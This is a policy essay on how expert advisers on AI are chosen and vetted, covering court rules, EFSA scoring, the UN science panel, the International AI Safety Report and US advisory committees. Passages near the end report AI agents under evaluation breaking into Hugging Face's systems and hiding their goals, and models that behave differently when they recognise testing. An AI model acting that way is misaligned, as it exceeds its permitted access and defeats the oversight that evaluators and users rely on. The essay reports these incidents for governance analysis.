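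In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty under *Daubert* from scientific experts to engineers and others who rely on experience. A passenger had died after a tyre burst on a minivan. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked for Michelin for ten years. He inspected the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The trial judge accepted that Carlson was qualified but excluded his opinion, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. Carlson could not say whether the tyre had run for 10,000 miles or 50,000, although his method depended on telling ordinary wear from signs of misuse. The Court said that judges may use the *Daubert* considerations where they fit, and that an expert must be as rigorous in court as in ordinary professional work.

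Judges applied these cases unevenly, and some let weak expert opinions go to the jury. An amendment to Rule 702 that took effect in December 2023 was meant to stop this. The side that calls an expert must now show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including enough facts or data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The evaluator would meet these rules on some questions but not others. Suppose the dispute is whether a model could have helped an intruder break into a company's network. She could describe how many times her team ran the test, which tools the model had, how often it succeeded and how well skilled people did on the same task. The lack of peer review would count against her reports, but a judge could still admit her opinion, especially if another laboratory had reproduced the result. If she said only that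 four years of experience had convinced her the model was dangerous, the judge should exclude that opinion. She would need a further basis for an opinion about what the intrusion cost the company.

This method suits assigning tasks better than choosing members, because a judge knows the question before deciding whether the expert can answer it. When the Commission picks a rapporteur and contributors, it could ask each of them what relevant work they have done and how they would reach an answer.

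### How the European Food Safety Authority scores its experts

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency, uses a points system to choose the scientists who assess risks in food. Its criteria show how AI experts might be scored, since in food safety, as in AI, much of the relevant work appears in official reports instead of journals.

Slides about EFSA's 2023 call for scientific panel members list a university diploma, work experience, English and "active scientific production" as eligibility requirements. *Expertise needed* (2023), a notice from the German risk assessment institute BfR, gives the minimum experience as seven years. EFSA's *Call for Expressions of Interest for Membership of the Scientific Panels* (2023) defines scientific production as at least five documents in the past five years. These may be peer-reviewed papers, scientific assessments for public authorities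 or a mixture, and the two types count equally at this first stage.

Eligible applicants then receive points. The weights in EFSA's *Call for Expressions of Interest for Membership of the Scientific Panels* (2017) and in the report on the 2023 call by EFSA (2024) are the same, but the pass mark is not:

| Criterion | 2017 call | 2023 call |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in scientific assessment | 40 | 40 |
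| Scientific excellence, shown by peer-reviewed papers | 40 | 40 |
| Experience in reviewing scientific work | 20 | 20 |
| Pass mark | 60 | 50 |

The lower pass mark helps people who do not publish in journals. Someone with no papers gets nothing for scientific excellence, so they can score at most 60 points (40 + 20). They needed all 60 to pass in 2017, but only 50 in 2023. The same arithmetic applies to a professor with many papers who has never assessed a risk for a government. The 2017 call also had an earlier round of points for managing projects and communicating science, which the agency later treated as useful extras.

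The evaluator has four years of experience, three years short of the minimum. EFSA lets a relevant doctorate count as professional experience, so a colleague with a four-year doctorate and three years of testing would meet the minimum. The evaluator's reports also count only if she did the work at the request of a public authority or an official reference centre. If an AI company commissioned them, she has no qualifying documents, even if the tests were identical.

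EFSA received 1,529 applications in 2023 and found 1,264 eligible. It rejected the others mostly because the applicants had too little scientific output or professional experience. Of the eligible applicants, 797 reached the pass mark, and EFSA proposed 183 of them for seats. About 40% of the 183 worked at universities, 38% at government or public research institutes and 14% at national risk assessment bodies. The remaining 8% included retired and self-employed people. So EFSA does propose experts from outside universities, though nearly all of them come from the public sector, partly because EFSA bars people with jobs in the food industry.

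The points only produced a list of candidates, more than four times as many as were eventually proposed. The executive director then chose from the list by expertise and independence, considering gender and geography when candidates were equally expert. Sitting panel members made up 9% of applicants, 18% of those who passed and 51% of those proposed. They may well have had the experience the panels needed, but the scoring grid alone gave no reason to expect that result.

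### How the methods compare

| Method | What decides | Likely result for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Card | Three recent years in a listed occupation | Four years would be enough without a degree |
| O-1A | Three kinds of proof, then standing in the field | Refused, unless her work has been influential |
| Rule 702 | The method behind each opinion | Admitted on tests she can explain |
| EFSA | Seven years and five documents, then points | Ineligible |

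A candidate with four years of experience meets the Blue Card's three-year minimum but falls short of EFSA's seven. Fixed minimums make the outcome easy for candidates to predict, but they are useful only if the number is sensible. The EU at least explained how it arrived at three years for the Blue Card. Seven years would be a strange minimum in a field as young as frontier AI testing. The O-1A criteria show candidates what evidence to collect, but not how an officer will weigh it. The outcome under Rule 702 can depend as much on the question the witness is asked to address as on the witness.

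Each method can be gamed in a different way. Employers can inflate a job title to fit a Blue Card occupation, and EFSA's count of five documents gives people a reason to split one assessment into several. The O-1A guidance has rules against padding. For example, an invitation to review a paper doesn't count unless the person reviewed it, and a membership that anyone can buy doesn't count either. Letters of support should explain how the writer knows the candidate's work. Courts have the best protection, because the other side has money at stake and can cross-examine the witness. Government advisers face no such opponent when they are chosen. Publishing candidates' names before appointment might help a little, since rivals and former colleagues could object, but it might also put good people off applying.

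For people outside universities, the Blue Card rule is the most generous if their occupation is on the list. The O-1A route is open to more kinds of work, but it favours people who can afford a good lawyer or whose employer will write detailed letters. Under Rule 702, professors and engineers alike must explain their methods. Carlson had worked at Michelin for ten years, and his case shows that a judge may still keep an experienced witness's opinion from the jury. Engineers at AI companies face a particular problem under the rule, because confidentiality agreements may stop them from explaining their methods at all.

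Rejected candidates also have very different chances of getting a decision changed. Authorities that refuse a Blue Card must give written reasons, and the applicant can challenge the refusal in a court, which can easily check whether someone worked for three years in the past seven. USCIS tells officers who refuse an O-1A petition at the second step to state their specific reasons. American trial judges usually explain their rulings on experts, but appeal courts overturn them only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can lawfully reach different conclusions about similar witnesses. In its 2017 call, EFSA told applicants they could go to the EU's General Court within two months or complain to the European Ombudsman. A court could compare an applicant's score with the published criteria. A rejected applicant to the AI panel could in principle also sue the Commission, but the court would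 have little basis for reviewing the decision because "equivalent experience" has no definition.

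## Two international assessments: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The United Nations required less formal proof of expertise than the European Commission did, setting no minimum degree, years of work or number of publications for members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and it writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The International AI Safety Report covers what the most advanced AI systems can do and the risks they pose. Britain commissioned it around its 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

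Both bodies summarise the evidence on AI without recommending policy. Much of that evidence comes from companies and has not been peer reviewed, so each body has had to decide what role companies may play as authors and as sources.

### Forty people from 2,600 applicants

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* sought "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", ranging from foundation models and robotics to disinformation and international law. Candidates applied for an unpaid three-year post with a form and a CV of at most three pages. The Secretary-General was to recommend 40 of them for their expertise and interdisciplinary perspective, balancing geography and gender and considering governments' nominations. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation.

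More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one in 65 got a seat. The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its education and science agency (UNESCO) and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The UN's *FAQ* calls the assessment merit-based but does not explain how reviewers compared, for example, a robotics engineer with a scholar of children's rights. No formal rule excluded engineers without a doctorate, but they couldn't know how much not having a doctorate would count against them.

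The 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models in 2025, by a count the panel later cited, but American and Chinese nationals can hold at most four seats. As in the EU, the country limit applies to members' nationality rather than where they work. At least seven members work for American universities or companies, though only two are American.

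The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and 72 member states not voting. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, objected to the UN's role rather than to anyone's qualifications. The UN reported that the delegate called the panel and the forum it reports to a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

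Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing his close links with Russian institutions and his management post at a leading state-owned bank. The UN's list describes the expert, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank. Since the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not vote against him alone. Voting on a whole list makes it harder for governments to bargain over individual scientists, but it also makes it harder to reject a bad choice.

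### Who the members are

The UN's *Panel Members* gives each person a biography of a few sentences. Sorted by main post, the 40 divide like this:

| Main post | Members |
|---|---|
| University | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research organisation or national AI programme | 3 |
| Charity or news organisation | 2 |
| No employer given | 2 |

Four of the seven company members work for large American technology firms. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The other three are a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, the head of a small company, CoastGIS, and Neznamov.

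The line between universities and companies is less sharp than it appears in the table. Savarese is also a professor at Stanford, at least three of the 26 academics co-founded companies, and Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese public laboratory, founded Alibaba Cloud.

Most members are computer scientists, but no biography mentions training or testing a frontier system. Nickel comes close, since he leads research at Meta on aligning frontier AI, which means making it behave as intended. Leslie Teo leads the team behind SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia that is well below the frontier. No biography lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. The biographies are short, so some members may have relevant experience that the UN left out.

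The panel has fewer domain experts than the UN's call might suggest. Bilal Mateen trained as a physician, Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights, and Teo used to be chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The list includes no specialist in epidemics or biological weapons, although the panel has to consider how much AI helps people make such weapons. The panel may consult outsiders informally, which could fill the gap if the members know whom to ask.

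### Company researchers as members or as a separate council

Panel members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests. During negotiations, the UN's June 2025 draft of the resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the July 2025 draft required it.

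These rules stop Google or Microsoft from telling an employee what to write, but they don't affect the employee's salary, shares or hopes of promotion. The EU's ban on ties to AI providers would keep all four off the panel in Brussels.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommended a main committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. Former employees could join, but well-paid consultants could not. A separate industry council, with members from large developers, small firms and companies that use AI, would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts. The council could add a footnote to the annual report if all its members agreed.

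The proposal relaxes the ban for its four working groups, which would collect the evidence. Each group would have 15 to 20 people and could include up to three experts with industry ties, or 15% to 20% of its members. Company staff hold a similar share of the seats on the actual UN panel, 17.5%, but they also help decide what the main report concludes.

Morse and colleagues want independent authors so that readers will trust the result. They also admit that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks", and expect companies to share more of it if they meet the experts regularly. In a council, everyone knows that a company's representative speaks for the company. But companies may send policy staff who represent them well rather than the engineers who know the answers, and a committee of outsiders may not know what to ask.

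A company researcher on the panel hears the discussion from the start and can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches a draft. A quarterly meeting would not replace that. But a confidentiality agreement may prevent the researcher from discussing exactly the points where the others need help, which would leave the panel with the researcher's conflict of interest and without the information. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that some large technology firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. During the negotiations, rich and developing countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have, but widely agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

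The Oxford design lets companies contribute their knowledge to the detailed work but keeps them away from the final wording, which seems a sensible compromise. However, a council of 40 governments would approve the annual report and could change its language by a two-thirds vote. That could do more harm than involving a few company employees. The UN panel's findings need no such approval, and the UN could adopt the industry council without the government one.

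How much industry ties distort advice is partly an empirical matter, and the best measurements come from drug and vaccine committees.

### One chair, many commenters

Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a single chair decides the Safety Report's scope, picks its writers and has final authority over the text. The writers draft it with guidance from senior advisers, whom the chair also appoints. People nominated by governments then comment on drafts, meeting at least twice for each report.

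If the nominees disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a compromise, and if they can't find one, the chair decides. Dissenters can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix, so a government can make its objection public but can't block or rewrite a finding. The British government wrote these procedures for the May 2024 and January 2025 versions and said they should be reviewed before later versions. The 2026 version still gives its chair ultimate responsibility.

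The nominees differ as a group from the writers. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* named 31 of them in July 2025, with Australia and the Philippines still to choose. Most were officials or government advisers, and the American was a lawyer at the Commerce Department. At least six worked at universities or research institutes. Japan chose a Sony executive, and Mexico chose the head of the company LobsterTel. Part of the nominees' job is to promote the findings at home, so a well-placed official who can't check a model evaluation may still be a good choice.

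Companies have less formal power than governments. Bengio thanks reviewers from industry and from civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Under the 2024 procedures, those reviewers have no vote and no right to the footnote that a country's nominee can have. A company's reviewer may point out a wrong figure or argue that a passage is unfair, but the chair can ignore the comment.

Readers can't easily tell how often the chair agrees, because the procedures don't require anyone to publish reviewers' comments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The Safety Report could do the same with little extra work. Anyone who suspected that a developer had softened a passage could then check the comments and replies.

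The Safety Report and the UN panel share people besides Bengio. Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the UN panel, was India's nominee for the Safety Report, and Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's. The panel's first report cites the Safety Report several times, including for its warning that safety testing depends on developers' goodwill. By Goldman's reasoning, a minister who finds the same warning in both documents should count the second as only weak confirmation of the first.

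### Published rules on work without peer review

Under the Safety Report's three-sentence rule on unreviewed work, authors may use sources that lack peer review, because the field moves quickly, but should cite "only high-quality sources". The procedures also call for authors to acknowledge the limits of their evidence and be open about sources and contributors' interests. The procedures do not define "high-quality", so in practice the writers and the chair decide which sources qualify.

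According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel, so they passed a vague resolution that left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the procedures from scratch. At the vote in February, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and to publish what they decided. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises to evaluate data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Two authors could both keep that promise and still disagree about whether to cite a company's test results.

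The IPCC's rules are much more specific. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, industry and research institutions, but must check the quality and validity of each one. They must supply copies of hard-to-obtain sources so that reviewers can read them. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and authors may not use blogs, social media or personal communications as sources.

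The IPCC strengthened these rules after a mistake. Its 2007 assessment said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The assessment took the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Tracing the claim to its origin would have shown that no study supported it.

The IPCC's ban on blogs would exclude important work if it were applied strictly to AI. In March 2025 METR posted on its website a measurement of the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs for the task. The UN panel cites both that post and a reviewed conference version dated 2026. It also reports a finding that this length doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure published after a year in review would be too low by a factor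 of three to eight.

The IPCC's requirements to check each unreviewed source and give reviewers a copy would suit AI better, because they take some work but don't force anyone to wait.

### What the UN panel cited

The panel's preliminary report has a section on whether anyone can measure AI properly, which is a fair place to see what kinds of evidence it uses. The section cites 17 sources:

| Type, as the panel lists it | Sources |
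|---|---|
| Preprint | 9 |
| Journal article or conference paper | 4 |
| European Commission or OECD | 2 |
| The International AI Safety Report | 1 |
| University database | 1 |

The panel cites fewer than a quarter of its sources in peer-reviewed form. Company staff wrote at least two of the nine preprints, one from OpenAI about a test of professional tasks and one from Anthropic about how people use its chatbot. The count slightly understates how many sources were reviewed, because authors often post a preprint and publish it later. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's paper on detecting when a language model is lying appeared at a conference in 2023, but the panel lists the preprint.

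The panel also cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to support its statement that developers have begun to restrict models above certain risk thresholds. A company's document is the best evidence of what its policy is, but it is weaker evidence that the company follows the policy, and weaker still that the policy works.

The panel has better evidence on medicine. It cites a randomised trial of AI in breast screening, published in *The Lancet*. Researchers could run that trial in ordinary clinics on a finished product, without needing to know how a company had trained it.

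The full list has 386 entries, but at least a dozen works appear twice, a small fault that suggests the panel had to work quickly.

### What can do the work of peer review

Suppose a company tests a new model before release and reports that it gave untrained volunteers no useful help in growing a dangerous virus, but keeps the test questions secret. Journal reviewers would see only what the company sent them, so an assessment body that wants to use the result could look for checks other than peer review.

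The most convincing check would be replication, in which a second team recruits new volunteers and repeats the test. However, if the company tested a version without filters and released one with them, outsiders would be testing the filters. The model may also become unavailable. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

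Rare behaviour is a further problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is

0.999ⁿ

This is about 90% for 100 attempts and 37% for 1,000. A team needs about 3,000 attempts to bring it down to 5%. A small replication that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that rare failures don't occur.

With **open data**, the company would publish its questions, the volunteers' work and the marks, so outsiders could check the scoring without running the model. For a virus test, though, this could give instructions to people who might misuse them. Published questions also end up in training data, and later models may then score well from memory. The UN panel notes that testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. The company could instead show the records to a few vetted reviewers, but everyone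 else would have to trust those reviewers.

In **joint testing**, a government institute or independent laboratory works with the company before release. It can choose its own questions and see things the public can't, but the company controls how much access it gets and for how long. Some methods need a lot of access. For example, researchers can train a program to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless the developer gives them access. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which could lead the company and its partner to the same wrong result.

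Computer-checked proof, where it applies, removes the need to trust the company. A program such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical argument, so if a company announces that its model has proved a theorem, anyone can run the check. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announcement. The proof does not show how many attempts failed or how much help the model had. Nobody can state as a theorem that a model gave volunteers no useful help with a virus, because that depends on what people do with its answers.

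For the virus test, joint testing with questions chosen by the outside partner is probably the best available option, especially if vetted biologists can read the records. An assessment that cites the result should state which version the testers used, how often they ran the test and who paid. An evaluator on the panel would quickly notice if a company had left these details out, and a biologist could judge whether the supposed help would have been useful.

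### The UN panel's first publications

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. United Nations University staff helped draft the report and answered to the panel on its content. The members presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. The first full report is due in 2027.

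The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that the companies being evaluated design most of the methods for testing safety, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. It also presents conflicting results on some subjects. For example, employment fell by roughly 15%, relative to other workers, among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

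António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged leaders to use the report and act without delay. A week later, however, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden wrote that the panel had not shown that it was independent. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not publish the amounts or conditions of their funding, or its members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues contrasted this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The IPCC is less open than the agency, since a standing committee reviews its authors' declarations in confidence.

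They also accused the panel of inconsistency. It warns that developers test their own systems, yet it bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. This criticism is a little unfair, since no other evidence exists for many frontier systems. But the panel could have explained how it allows for the problem, and the critics are right to ask it to. They add that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of some prominent members. That may be so, but people who think a risk is serious also tend to study it, and this resemblance alone doesn't show that the panel chose its emphasis badly.

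The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel can be as non-political as its mandate requires. He argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk involves political assumptions, and that the panel's enthusiasm for spreading AI could deepen poorer countries' dependence on the companies whose power it warns about. Economists and people from those countries would be better placed than engineers to judge the effects of that dependence, and adding more engineers would not settle the dispute.

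The panel's next publication was much narrower, a brief released on 21 September about a single incident. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel concluded that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

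The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports, so a brief within a few months is fast. This kind of work is also the hardest to check, because outsiders can't rerun the incident and most of the records presumably belong to the two companies. The panel published the brief as an advance unedited version, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, its briefs generally get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. An error in a company's account would be more likely to survive in a brief.

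## United States panels: broad wording that leaves the choice to the appointer

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders who advise the president or a federal agency. It requires a balanced membership but doesn't define an expert. Congress can set a stricter test when it creates a particular committee, but for AI it has mostly used or considered wording that almost any prominent person in the field could satisfy.

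### What fair balance requires

The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees the committees. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* reproduces the Act, which requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in "the functions to be performed". An engineer's best argument for a seat rests on the word "functions", because a committee whose function is to judge tests of frontier systems arguably needs someone who can tell a good test from a bad one.

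That argument would probably fail in court. *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that courts have given agencies broad discretion over committee balance. Of the nine departments and agencies GAO examined, only the Environmental Protection Agency consistently collected information about its experts' points of view and used it to balance committees. An agency without that information would struggle to show that its committees were balanced.

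A 2001 GSA rule already required agencies to write a plan for balancing the membership of any committee they chose to set up. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) explains that when a statute creates a committee, Congress decides the balance as it drafts the law. GSA only recommended a plan for these committees, so if the statute was vague, nobody had to define the balance more precisely later.

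Under the 2001 rule, Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 41.102–3.60*, technical committees should also include people with "demonstrated professional or personal qualifications" and relevant experience. An engineer without a degree could easily have met that test, and so could many people who had never seen a model trained. GSA's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025) explains that the agency rewrote its rules in December 2025 to remove material that no statute requires.

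### Independent experts and representatives

Outsiders on these committees usually serve in one of two capacities. A special government employee gives their own best judgement, works no more than 130 days a year and files a financial disclosure. A representative speaks for a company, union or other group and may be openly biased. Agencies don't review representatives for conflicts of interest.

An engineer who works for a frontier developer and owns its shares could not sit on the EU's Scientific Panel, but she could sit on a US panel as either a special government employee or a representative of the AI industry. As a special government employee, she would commit a crime if she took part, without a waiver, in a matter with a direct and predictable effect on those shares. She could take part as a representative without anyone checking what she owns, though her colleagues would know to treat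 her advice as the industry's.

The official responsible for the appointment grants a waiver by reading the committee member's disclosure and certifying in writing that the need for her services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest" (U.S. Code, *Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest*). The official must grant the waiver before she takes part. Even reading papers for a meeting can count as taking part, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Waivers Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 208(b)(3) for Members of Advisory Committees* (1992).

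This test suits frontier AI fairly well, because the official must ask whether anyone without the conflict knows the same things. If a former employee with no shares could do the job, the case for a waiver is weak. However, the person who wants the engineer on the committee also decides whether her conflict matters.

Some agencies avoided the question. GAO found that the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior appointed most or all of their members as representatives, including people who were there to give expert advice. The departments treated some of these experts as representatives of their field, which the Office of Government Ethics agreed was inappropriate. GAO found that checks were missing, but it didn't judge whether any of these members had a conflict of interest or gave bad advice. *Conflict-of-Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees*, a recommendation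 from ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, proposed a minimum disclosure for every member, whatever their status.

*Fairly Balanced* (Brown, 2008) found that officials apply a double standard, judging experts by professional competence and representatives by political interests. For an AI committee, officials could therefore overlook a professor's views on regulation because she sits as an expert, or fail to ask whether a company's representative understands its models.

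### How Congress describes an AI expert

In 2021, Congress created two AI bodies in the same law but set very different qualification tests for their members. Bills introduced in March and June 2026 would create two more commissions.

| Body | Who appoints | Background required |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | Secretary of Commerce | "broad and interdisciplinary expertise and perspectives" |
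| National AI Research Resource Task Force | Its co-chairs | "technical experts in artificial intelligence or related subjects" |
| Economy of the Future Commission (bill S. 4046) | Four congressional leaders | For outsiders, national recognition in AI technology, education, workforce retraining or taxation |
| Robotics commission (bill S. 4686) | Four congressional leaders and the President | "recognized experts" in robotics, its uses or its effects on competitiveness |

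The U.S. Code provision *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists universities, companies, civil rights and disability rights groups, and federal laboratories as sources of members. Members must be "qualified to provide advice" on subjects from research and ethics to security and commercial use, but the law does not define what makes someone qualified. The Secretary doesn't have to appoint anyone who builds or evaluates AI systems, though such people should be especially useful for one of the committee's duties, advising on progress towards artificial general intelligence.

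The task force's test was much stricter. All 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations, had to be technical experts. The test may have been strict because the task force had a narrow job, planning a shared national facility for AI research, though the phrase "related subjects" still allowed some discretion. As a result, the law guaranteed no seat to anyone who knew about the facility's effects on privacy or civil rights.

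Both 2026 bills rely on recognition, which is a poor measure of knowledge about frontier AI. The head of a large AI company is nationally recognised almost by definition. An evaluator whose reports only a few dozen specialists read might not be, even if those specialists think highly of her. The bills also don't specify whose recognition counts, whereas Goldman's novice could at least ask who had appraised an expert.

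The U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) also requires "appropriate professional experience", which should exclude people who are merely famous. But an expert in any one of the Act's three areas qualifies, so trade economists could lawfully fill all 18 seats. Any seat still empty 45 days after the commission's creation would be eliminated. This favours candidates who can serve at once over engineers who must first arrange leave from a company.

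### Six outsiders on the Economy of the Future Commission

Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced S. 4046, or U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), in March. The commission would recommend laws to deal with the economic effects of AI. Congressional leaders would choose its ten voting members:

| Appointed by | Members of Congress | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
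| Senate majority leader | 1 | 2 |
| Speaker of the House | 1 | 2 |
| Senate minority leader | 1 | 1 |
| House minority leader | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

Four deputy secretaries, from the departments of education, labour, commerce and the treasury, would sit without votes.

Each outsider needs recognition in only one of the four listed fields, because the word "or" joins them. The six could all be tax specialists. To see how easily a field could go missing, suppose each leader picked a field by lot for each seat, with equal chances. The chance of getting no AI technologist would be

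(3/4)⁶ ≈ 0.18

and the chance of covering all four fields would be only 1,560 in 4,096, or about 38%. Leaders don't draw lots, of course, and they might agree on a sensible mix. But the bill doesn't require them to compare lists, and each could reasonably expect another to find the technologist.

The commission's first task would be to estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of roughly a thousand industries, and to state its confidence in the estimates. It would have seven months from the bill becoming law, but might have only five if it first met as late as day 60. Someone who builds or evaluates AI systems could help judge what they may soon be able to do, while a labour economist could estimate how employers would respond. Labour economics isn't on the bill's list either, although an economist might qualify under retraining or taxation.

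The commission could get some of this knowledge in other ways. Its co-chairs could hire staff and consultants, and it could compel companies to provide documents and witnesses, a power few advisory bodies have. A technologist on the staff might be more useful than one among the members, because staff would do much of the detailed work. But the members would decide what to request and believe, and they could leave a consultant's warning out of the report.

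The bill's independence rule is much stricter than its test of expertise. Leaders may not appoint anyone with "any personal or financial interest in the discharge of any of the duties". Those duties cover the merits of open-weight models (which anyone can download), access to companies' computing power, electricity for data centres and tax policy. An engineer who works at an AI company has an obvious interest in several of these. Read literally, the clause would also exclude a teacher whose school might receive money for training, and perhaps all taxpayers.

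The clause has no minimum sum, unlike the EU's €10,000 threshold for declaring investments, and doesn't provide for waivers. It doesn't require candidates to disclose their interests, and the leader making the appointment decides whether a candidate has any. That leader could therefore reject every builder, or appoint an investor and declare the interest too remote to matter.

The bill exempts the commission from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its fair-balance rule and open-meeting requirements, so the Act would not fill these gaps. The bill also exempts the commission from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders would have trouble finding out how leaders chose its members.

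### Chief executives on federal boards

In 2024, on President Biden's orders, the Department of Homeland Security created a board on AI in essential services such as pipelines and railways. At least ten of its 22 members were chief executives, according to TRT World. They included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. The heads of Delta Air Lines and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman knew AI as buyers. Academics and politicians also had seats.

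In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure, developed with the board. On the day President Trump took office two months later, the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, an order broad enough to cover the AI board. The board had first met in May 2024, so it had little time to show whether its unusual membership produced good advice.

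President Trump's science council has even more company leaders. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the members as the nation's "foremost luminaries in science and technology". *Trump Names Tech Industry Leaders to PCAST* (Edwards, 2026) gives the maximum size as 24, so the first 13 appointments left room for 11 more. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD are among the 13, and both also sat on the 2024 board under President Biden.

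R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) traces each member's interest in AI. Some members' companies sell chips, servers or cloud computing, and two members founded nuclear power companies that stand to gain from data centres' demand for electricity. The one academic, John Martinis, is a Nobel-winning physicist who also co-founded a quantum computing company. The nuclear founders know energy, but none of the 13 is a labour economist, and none was appointed for expertise in medicine or law.

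Deborah Stine, who worked for the council under President Obama, told *Science* that these councils typically reflect the president's priorities, R&D World reports. The law permits this, but it makes the membership a better guide to the president's interests than to who knows the most about AI.

A newer federal group may have no outside members. In October 2026 the president named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The group has 120 days, until early 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover groups made up entirely of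 federal employees, so if the force includes only officials, the Act's requirement for balanced membership won't apply.

### California's advisers and the meaning of "builder"

California's governor chose very different people in September 2026. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins works on AI alignment. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study used to run the White House science office. Rob Reich of Stanford advised the federal AI Safety Institute, which tests models. Jason Goldman was a product leader at Google and Twitter and the first White House chief digital officer.

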